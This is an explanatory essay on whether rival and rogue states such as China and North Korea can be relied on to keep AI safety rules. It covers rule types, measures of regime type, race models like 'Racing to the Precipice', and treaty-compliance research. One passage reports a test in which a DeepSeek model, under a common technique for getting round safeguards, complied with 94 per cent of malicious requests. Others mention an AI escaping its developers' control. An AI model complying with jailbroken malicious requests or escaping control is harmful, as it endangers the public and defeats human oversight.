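# Can Rival and Rogue States Be Relied On to Follow AI Safety Rules?

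## The question, the rules at stake and the terms used

An AI safety rule is a law, treaty term, pledge or internal order that limits how people build, test, use or pass on artificial intelligence, to prevent serious harm. Governments write such rules for companies and for their own armed forces, and since about 2023 they have also tried to agree on some of them with each other. The United States and China, which have the most capable AI, are rivals that distrust each other's intentions. The question also covers states such as North Korea, which has defied earlier security rules and is under sanctions for it. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether governments like these will keep common rules on AI, and about what follows if some never accept any. Much of the evidence comes from older fields, above all arms control and the study of treaties.

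US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and neither can look inside the other's systems. If a drone destroys a radar station, the wreckage looks the same whether an officer or software chose the target. Human control is the requirement that people make, or can stop, decisions to use force that involve AI. It depends on software and staff procedure, so an update can remove the officer's role overnight without changing the hardware that satellites photograph.

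### Four kinds of rule

How easily an outsider could notice a breach depends on what the rule limits.

Limits on use forbid certain applications of a system that a state may lawfully own. They include rules requiring human control of weapons and the narrower understanding of November 2024, when, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Washington and Beijing first agreed that humans and not AI would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Observers can see a strike but can seldom tell whether a human or a machine decided on it. There are sometimes clues. For example, a drone that flies on to its target after jamming has cut its radio link is steering itself, although a person may have picked the target beforehand. Nuclear launch procedures offer no such clue until they are used. Bans on AI for domestic repression can be just as hard to police. Dario Amodei, chief executive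 of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, without any clear moment at which outsiders could tell what was happening.

Limits on development and testing apply earlier. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes one that Amodei has proposed, under which outside assessors would test models above a set threshold of computing power and the state could block a release that posed unacceptable risks, for instance in cybersecurity or biological weapons. A cap on the size of training runs would be another. The largest runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, so satellites can find the data centres, but the images do not show what the chips are computing. Released models are easier to examine, because anyone with access can test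 them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a US government centre's tests of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and chose its examples to support tighter controls on China. Still, the centre could run the tests without Beijing's permission, which would not have been possible with a model that an army keeps to itself.

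Limits on transfer cover chips, models and know-how. Inspectors can count chips, but a company can also rent them abroad without moving any across a border. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China to cover overseas data centres used in this way, AsiaOne reported. Transfers of trained models can be harder to detect, because an official can hand an ally a copy on a drive. If a developer instead publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter, the breach is public but cannot be undone. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities, leaves traces mainly in the logs of the company whose model is queried, so the first to detect it is likely to be a private firm with a commercial interest in the matter. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories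 of distillation on a large scale.

Duties to notify oblige a state to tell others about an accident, a test or a dangerous discovery. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A state breaches such a duty by staying silent, so outsiders can recognise the breach only after learning of the incident some other way. In 1986 the Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A model that escapes its developers' control inside a closed military network produces no comparable signal. Washington and Beijing have agreed on human control and on alerts, two rules whose breach outsiders may well miss. Inspectors could at least count chips, but Washington imposes the rule on chips alone, without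 Beijing's agreement.

### What it means to rely on a state

Compliance means behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason. People who say a government can be relied on to comply may mean any of three things. They may expect it to comply because compliance serves its interests. They may trust it to comply even when compliance does not serve its interests. Or they may mean that others could detect a breach in time to respond, in which case the government's motives matter much less.

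Nuclear launch is an easy case for prediction. No leader gains from software that starts a nuclear war by mistake, so both governments can be expected to keep humans in that decision. Prediction gives the opposite answer for two fleets of drones if the side whose software fires without waiting for an officer wins the exchange. Each side would then be at a disadvantage if it complied, so only trust or detection could justify relying on it to do so. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", which is plausible for nuclear weapons but doubtful for drones.

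Treaty law distinguishes between signing, ratifying, violating and withdrawing from a treaty, which everyday talk of "breaking promises" runs together. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its purpose in the meantime, but the treaty's terms bind the state only once it gives formal consent by ratifying. A state violates a treaty when it acts against terms that bind it. It withdraws lawfully when it leaves as the treaty allows, usually after a period of notice, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. Whether a state has ratified a treaty does not settle whether it will comply. The United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions in 1996 and never ratified it, yet held no such test in the quarter century that followed.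 The Soviet Union ratified the ban on biological weapons and went on making them in secret.

A lawful exit can harm a partner who has disarmed as much as cheating can, but it comes with six months' warning, which is a long time in AI. A spoken understanding between two leaders gives even less protection, because it goes through none of these steps and either leader can drop it without breaking a law.

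### Regime type and how researchers measure it

Regime type is the way a state is ruled, from liberal democracy through party or military rule to rule by one person. Many people expect democracies to keep rules more consistently than autocracies do, because courts, legislatures and a free press can expose a breach and punish the leader responsible. Researchers mainly use two measures of regime type to test that claim.

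The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines electoral democracy by free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, elected officials who hold power, and parties that can compete on reasonably equal terms. Liberal democracy adds checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. V-Dem combines these criteria in an index from 0 to 1. At the end of 2025 it counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Liberal democracies held 7 per cent of the world's people. Another 19 per cent lived in what *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (UTS, 2026) calls a "democratic shell", with fair elections but badly weakened checks.

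Polity, the older measure, comes from the Center for Systemic Peace in the United States. It has six components, which UCF's *The Polity Project* groups under executive recruitment, constraints on the executive and political competition. Coders subtract a country's autocracy score from its democracy score to get a result between −10 and +10, and researchers usually treat +6 and above as democratic. The Polity5 dataset covers 1800 to 2018, according to Our World in Data, so statistical studies that use it don't cover the years when AI rules appeared.

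How a country is classified can depend heavily on the measure and year chosen, as the United States shows. V-Dem reported that the country's score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, placing it 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. They found that its elections were stable and that the steepest fall was in the measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president, which lost a third of its value in one year. The Center for Systemic Peace went further and listed 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, as a successful coup. On either assessment, the checks that weakened are among those on which the case for democratic reliability rests.

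Autocracies also differ from one another. Tom Ginsburg, in *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), lists royal dictatorships, military juntas and people's republics, along with states that hold elections but where the winner dismantles the courts. In a personalist regime, one leader rules and no party, army or other body can check him. Ginsburg observes that courts in autocracies often settle commercial disputes and discipline low-level officials, but do not hold the centre of power to account. If he is right, an autocracy could enforce strict AI rules on its companies and none on its leadership.

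"Autocracy" and "opposed values" are also different things. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy and places Saudi Arabia near the bottom of its index, yet both are partners of the United States. Ginsburg argues that most present-day autocrats care more about staying in power than about spreading a doctrine. A ruler whose aim is survival may have good reason to want rules against uncontrolled AI. Ginsburg does expect autocracies to prefer looser commitments, with negotiation in place of judges, and to have more use for economic law than for rules that constrain them on security. This preference bears on which AI rules they would sign, but it does not show that they would break the ones they had signed.

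### The term "rogue state"

The label "rogue state" is American. Ronald Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985, and officials under Bill Clinton made "rogue state" a common term in the 1990s. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, set out the idea in a 1994 article in *Foreign Affairs*, where he called them "backlash states" and listed Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern" in 2000, but George W. Bush's administration brought the earlier term back.

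Critics object that states are called "rogue" for being enemies rather than for their conduct. The political scientist Robert Litwak pointed out that international law has no such category and that Washington applied the label selectively: Cuba received it largely because of US domestic politics, while Syria, which the United States itself accused of sponsoring terrorism, often escaped it because American diplomats wanted Syria in peace talks with Israel. Others apply the term to the United States. A reply to Amodei in the magazine Current Affairs described the country as a power that had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another into submission.

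Defining a rogue state by its conduct answers part of the objection. On this definition, a rogue state is a government that repeatedly defies security rules most states accept and is sanctioned or isolated for it. North Korea fits, since it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested nuclear weapons and has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006. But the requirement of sanctions or isolation still favours powerful states, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions against itself. A great power can therefore do what would make a smaller state a rogue without meeting the definition. This makes the term useful for discussing the problem of isolated states, but not for ranking states by how well they keep rules.

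### Three positions

Amodei argues that democracies must keep the lead in AI because autocracies will not restrain themselves. If companies in democratic countries all slowed down, he writes, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he sees no enforcement that could stop them. He would deny China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully. His company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months and argues that safety talks with China go best from that position. Bessent agrees about the talks and doubts they would go the same way if China held the United States' current lead, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*.

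Amodei's reasons have less to do with autocracy than they first appear to. Any government would be tempted by a huge prize if there were no enforcement, and he himself complains that policymakers in Washington have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation because there is so much money in AI. Regime type matters to his argument because he believes democracies can bind their own companies by law, and because he fears what an autocracy would do with the lead. He also wants firm limits on democracies, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance at home. In a later essay, published in June 2026, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would gradually admit less aligned countries if their conduct met its standards. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, nonetheless accuses him and his company of ignoring evidence against their view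 of China.

Others expect shared danger to make rivals cooperate whatever their values. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy of a democratic alliance racing ahead of China flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argues that if nobody knows how to control a machine more capable than people, the side that builds it first loses along with everyone else, so self-interest gives each government a reason to forbid it at home. In China, Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, fault Anthropic for urging tougher measures when it could have advocated dialogue. The reply in *Current Affairs*, quoted at length in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, adds the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for defence look like aggression to another and provoke the arms race that both feared.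 Cooperation of this kind depends on governments believing that the danger is real and that it threatens them too. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

A third group would trust no government and rely only on rules that others can check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust each other, the plan depends on verification, in which one party gathers evidence that another is keeping an agreement. Regime type then matters less, but it still matters because a closed society can hide more from inspectors than an open one. The plan deals with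 training, which inspectors can check partly by counting chips and buildings. Human control over weapons is much harder to check because a software update can remove it.

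## Game models of why rival states cut safety

Amodei expects autocracies to keep building if democracies slow down, while Tegmark expects fear of uncontrollable AI to hold every government back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which each would be right. In both cases governments act rationally in their own interest, but the cases differ in how much a state gains by racing alone.

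### Two games and the trust they require

Suppose that two states each choose either to restrain their AI programme for the sake of safety or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's, and higher is better. In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so:

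| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it should restrain. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it should race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning stable outcomes in which neither state gains by changing only its own choice.

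Suppose A is unsure whether B will show restraint, and let p be the probability that it will, in A's estimate. Restraint is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or when p is at least two thirds. So even a government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival keeping the rule does better on average by breaking it.

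Raising the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives A a higher payoff whatever B does, 5 instead of 4 if B restrains itself and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The average payoff from racing is 3p + 2, which exceeds 4p at every possible p. Trust therefore doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not. Both states race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had restrained themselves. Restraint becomes possible only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty that lowers the lone racer's payoff by more than 1, a good chance of detection or a threat of sabotage.

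In the assurance game, how much trust a state needs before it restrains itself depends on how much it loses if its rival betrays it. If the state that restrains alone got 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two thirds to a half. A reserve of chips that a betrayed state could quickly switch on might have this effect, even if neither government trusted the other more. B faces the same threshold, so A has to guess B's payoffs as well as its intentions. If A wrongly believes that B would gain from racing alone, it will expect B to race and will race itself.

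### How dangerous AI has to seem

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled how countries' beliefs determine which game they are in. Their paper for the American research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, was written with the United States and China in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, the country that builds AGI first gets a payoff A and the other gets B. Racing makes a country more likely to be first, but if either country races, both suffer a shared harm c from misuse, loss of control or war. If x is the chance that a restrained country still comes first against a racing one, the gain from racing alone is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and in an assurance game if it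 is less than c.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a restrained country beats a racing one a quarter of the time. The gain from racing is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries race. If it is 3, restraint is possible, but each country needs to see at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will restrain itself, which is again the gain divided by the cost. If the cost is 20, a one-in-ten chance is enough.

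*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines the danger as the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If both sides pause, each gets zero. Racing alone brings either victory or disaster, so it is worth less than a pause once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good victory would be and D is how bad disaster would be. The post concludes that a danger of 10 per cent is enough to make an agreement feasible if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, while 50 per cent is needed if the two are equal in size.

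These figures mark the point at which restraint becomes possible, though still far from likely. The post's payoffs imply that at a danger of exactly 10 per cent, a state would have to be certain that its rival would show restraint. At 20 per cent, it would need to put the chance of that restraint at about 44 per cent or more. This assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, the states are still in an assurance game, but the required chance rises to about 62 per cent.

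Analysts who expect a race usually give less weight to the danger or more to the benefits of winning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because that formula has no term for disaster, slowing down for safety always lowers a state's security, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a later one. Officials may well agree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests they could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

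Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, raises a harder objection. He argues that governments convinced enough of AI's power to fear it will also be convinced that the side a few months behind could stay behind for good. In RAND's terms, A − B then rises together with c, so a greater fear of AI need not move the two countries out of the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from much the same assumptions, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be militarily decisive and that states put survival first. But they argue that the race itself would make great-power war and loss of control more likely, so rational states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether the danger grows faster than the prize, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

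In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can differ in strength. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm of a catastrophe against the benefit of a safe win. If the states are equally strong and the race is winner-takes-all, with a result that depends mostly on capability, the paper's formulas imply that both race when the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

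The outcome is different when one state has a large lead, such as an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the benefit, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is the outcome that critics of a pause fear. In the model it arises from relative position alone, with no difference in values or form of government between the two states.

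All these results apply to states that have not yet decided whether to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers what happens once the race has begun. If the rival is going ahead anyway, a state suffers the same catastrophe whether or not it waits, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. The same is true in RAND's model, where c appears in the payoff for both choices when the other country races. Tan concludes that greater danger does not deter states already in a race, and that accidents short of total disaster won't stop them either. His argument holds only if one state's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, restraint does reduce the danger, because a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely.

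### Racing to the precipice

States choose whether to race and how much safety to give up. Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

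A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ. It would then get just under s − Δ, its own chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). The laggard therefore stays back as long as

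s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it from being overtaken, which is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, Δ/e, capped at 1. The paper gives the same formula and describes the teams reaching this level in steps, each cutting a little safety in response to the other, until the laggard no longer gains by going lower. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader settles at 0.4. The laggard could then win at a safety level just under 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, so it has no reason to try.

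The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2, then the average risk over all possible leads, calculated from the paper's formula with µ = 1.

| Enmity | Leader's safety at a lead of 0.2 | Disaster risk at that lead | Average risk, two teams | Average risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 19% | 39% |

More teams raise the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. A higher µ, which makes skill matter more relative to cutting safety, reduces the risk in every case.

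Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give a risk of zero under complete ignorance, 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everything. Openness is therefore safer than secrecy in that case, but secrecy is safer at higher enmity and higher µ. These results concern information about who is ahead. The model contains no agreement between the teams, so it does not imply that inspections to check compliance make a race more dangerous.

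Enmity comes closest to representing opposed values in these models. A state has an enmity of 1 if it thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, whether that state is a democracy or an autocracy. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the laggard's. If the United States leads, then on this model its safety level depends on how much China fears an American victory. American leaders could then be more cautious if they made that victory less threatening to China, for instance by credibly promising to share the benefits or to leave the Chinese government in place. Amodei's plan to use the lead against autocracies would have the opposite effect, unless the lead were so large that the laggard gave up.

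### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is the most dangerous kind, and each team chooses its level of safety directly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changes both features. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing gives −e, and winning gives 0.

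Making the powerful version safer makes each deployment less likely to cause a disaster, but it also makes states more willing to deploy. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, an equilibrium exists in which both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though further cuts would lower it. The paradox matters less between bitter enemies, because they are more willing to deploy the dangerous version anyway.

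They also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and two evenly matched states can each wait for a safer version. The most reckless state is one that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning if it cuts safety, provided that enmity is high. Lower enmity never increased the risk in their model, whatever the values of the other parameters. In the earlier model, by contrast, the stronger team always wins and the weaker one never gets to gamble.

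This means that chip controls reduce the danger if they leave a rival too weak to try to catch up, but increase it if they leave the rival desperate and still able to compete. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap between rivals. They suggest that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy, may work better.

### Races that last for years

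Real programmes run for years, and governments react to each other's actions. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to repeated rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive. Two states can then sustain restraint by each threatening to race permanently if the other races. The threat works best when AGI seems far off and when restrained development brings more benefit along the way than mutual racing. If AGI might arrive in the next round, a state that cheated could win before the other punished it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

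Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game, and when the risk is high, only pacing is. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing but does not remove the racing equilibrium.

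Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This qualifies the earlier finding that knowledge of capabilities is dangerous. Teams that make a single choice may be safer if they don't know who is ahead, but rivals that respond to each other over time need to see each other's capabilities. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement between countries holds only while each side still has time to respond to a secret advance.

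### Assumptions that change the answer

Most of these models end when one side wins. That may fit superintelligence, if the first country to build it could prevent others from doing so, but it does not fit most of the rules that governments have discussed. Rules on drones or incident alerts, for example, do not involve a race that one side finally wins. Abraham and colleagues point out that when a contest has no known last round, patient rivals can sustain restraint through the threat of retaliation, even in a prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that rules on military use are easier to sustain than a limit on development, provided that each side can see what the other does. However, a state usually cannot see whether its rival is keeping humans in control.

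The size of the prize is uncertain even for superintelligence. If a laggard can copy the leader's model within months, coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first, so there is less to gain from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the extreme case, in which competing AI companies all publish their findings immediately. None can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete. Easy copying also creates a risk that a single-winner model leaves out, since a second builder with poor safeguards can cause the disaster that the first avoided.

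The models also treat each state as one player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this among their work's limitations and give the American election cycle as an example, since a governing party may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. An autocrat's interests can also differ from his country's. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader observes that fast progress might let an ageing leader live almost indefinitely. In a personalist regime, nobody could stop such a leader from putting the country at risk for that chance. The chief executives of AI companies might feel the same temptation.

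Companies matter most where the state does not direct them. Gan assumes that three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Under a common rule, the transition takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partly and much of the benefit is lost. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."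 In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race. A government that does not bind its own companies cannot offer restraint in development to a rival, even if it wants to.

### Reasons to want safety anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* subtracts safety from a team's score, so every precaution makes the team less likely to win. Soldiers have reason to disagree, because a weapon that misidentifies targets wastes ammunition and kills its own side. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major military powers had held back fully autonomous weapons because they feared civilian deaths and accidental escalation. An unreliable system can also slow a programme down. Abraham and colleagues note that small accidents might provoke a public backlash and make the hasty country lose its lead. Where safety means reliability, states will pursue it without a treaty, whatever their form of government.

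That incentive has not always been enough, even when the danger fell mainly on the side taking the risk. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents in the United States as the US military rushed new aircraft into service during the Second World War. Their model gives similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, because that state still fears losing the race.

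Reliability is also different from human control. A drone that hits the right target 99 times in 100 may be reliable enough for a general and still leave no officer time to stop it. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his approval, in case communications failed. He knew this increased the chance of "something foolish down the chain of command", but accepted the risk for the sake of speed. He was a democratic leader, and he loosened human control over his most dangerous weapons for reasons that any of these models would predict.

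Autocrats may have their own reason not to cut safety. If Ginsburg is right that most of them care above all about staying in power, they should fear any armed force that might stop obeying them, including software that escapes control or that a rival faction could reprogram. Losing power would harm the ruler personally, so this risk does not cancel out in the way Tan describes. Tan proposes stopping the race either by sharing the prize or through private liability, a loss that falls on whoever deploys an unsafe system. Fear of a coup might work like a crude form of private liability.

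The same fear can also make a ruler resist the rules. A ruler who distrusts his army may want fewer humans in the chain of command, because officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd and a machine that works as designed will not. He has strong reason to insist that AI obey him, but much less reason to accept limits on what he may order it to do. The argument therefore shows that an autocrat has an interest in preventing loss of control, including in nuclear forces, but not necessarily in keeping weapons in general under human control.

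### What outsiders cannot see

A model can show that restraint depends on how hostile the rivals are, how large the prize is and how dangerous leaders think AI is, but it cannot measure these factors in Washington or Beijing, and its inputs are often guesses. Roussel and colleagues took their 15 per cent risk from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They argue that governments increasingly share this worry, and cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI.

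More recent signs are mixed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though its author is unsure what to make of it. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within weeks of agreeing to the alert channel, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In RAND's analysis, the two governments need a shared view of the danger, and each must know that the other holds it, so it is not enough for each leader to worry in private.

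A state's conduct does not reveal which game it is in, because a government that would race even against a rival it fully trusted behaves exactly like one that would stop if it trusted its rival a little more. Inspections, hotlines or a record of kept promises might sway the distrustful government, but they would fail with the other unless they also reduced what it gains from racing.

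## Statistical studies of whether democracies keep treaties better

Political scientists have counted how often governments break agreements on money, human rights, alliances, weapons and the conduct of war, though they cannot observe how much a government would gain by breaking one. Overall, they have found that democracies are at most modestly better than autocracies at keeping agreements. In several studies, most of the difference comes from regimes in which one leader rules unchecked.

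### Reasons to expect democracies to comply

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. The political scientist James Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 to explain military crises. A leader who threatens war in public and then backs down looks weak or incompetent, so a rival has reason to believe the threat. The same reasoning applies to treaties, since opponents can easily attack a president who campaigned for a treaty and then broke it. Courts can add legal consequences where a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law, and a free press makes it more likely that someone learns of the breach.

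Elections discourage treaty breaches only if voters object to them, and sometimes voters prefer the breach. *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, by Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, cites work by Parente (2023) on Inter-American Court rulings that implicated armed forces. As a presidential election approached, governments became more likely to comply with these rulings if the public did not support the military, and less likely if it did.

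*Violating International Law Is Contagious* (Dothan, 2022) combines two other arguments, both about the future. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman holds that a state which keeps a burdensome promise shows future partners that it will not betray them for a quick gain. A state with a good reputation then has more to lose from a single breach. Ginsburg adds, in a book on democracies and international law, that democratic leaders look further ahead. An autocrat who may face prison or worse if he loses power has to put the present first, while an elected leader can retire safely and may want a treaty to bind successors.

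The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose a state gets 4 a year while both sides keep an agreement, 5 in a year when it cheats unnoticed, and 2 a year once the agreement has collapsed. Its leader values each year at a fraction d of the year before. Keeping the agreement is worth 4/(1 − d), and cheating is worth 5 + 2d/(1 − d) if it is discovered after one year, so the leader should keep the agreement if d is at least a third. If the other side needs n years to discover the breach, the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 1/3. A leader therefore gains from a breach that stays hidden for two years if they value next year at less than about 58 per cent of this one. For a breach that stays hidden for five years, the threshold is 80 per cent.

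It is unclear whether democratic leaders have the higher d, meaning that they give more weight to future benefits. An autocrat who expects to rule for decades may care more about a treaty's distant benefits than a president with two years left in office. Ginsburg's data are also mainly about how much states use international law. He found that democracies sign more treaties, bring more cases to international courts and belong to organisations with more precise obligations. States that do these things can still break the law, and Dothan notes that Ginsburg himself does not regard democracy as a guarantee of compliance.

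### Reasons to doubt it

Jessica Weeks, another political scientist, argued in 2008 that many autocrats face audience costs too. The audience is the small group of officials or officers around the leader, who can punish him if they can plot without his finding out and can expect to keep their own positions afterwards. Foreign governments must also be able to see that he is vulnerable. The Soviet leadership met these conditions in 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues secured the support of the secret police and removed him, and nearly all of them stayed in office. Stalin's colleagues could not have organised such a plot because he controlled the secret police himself.

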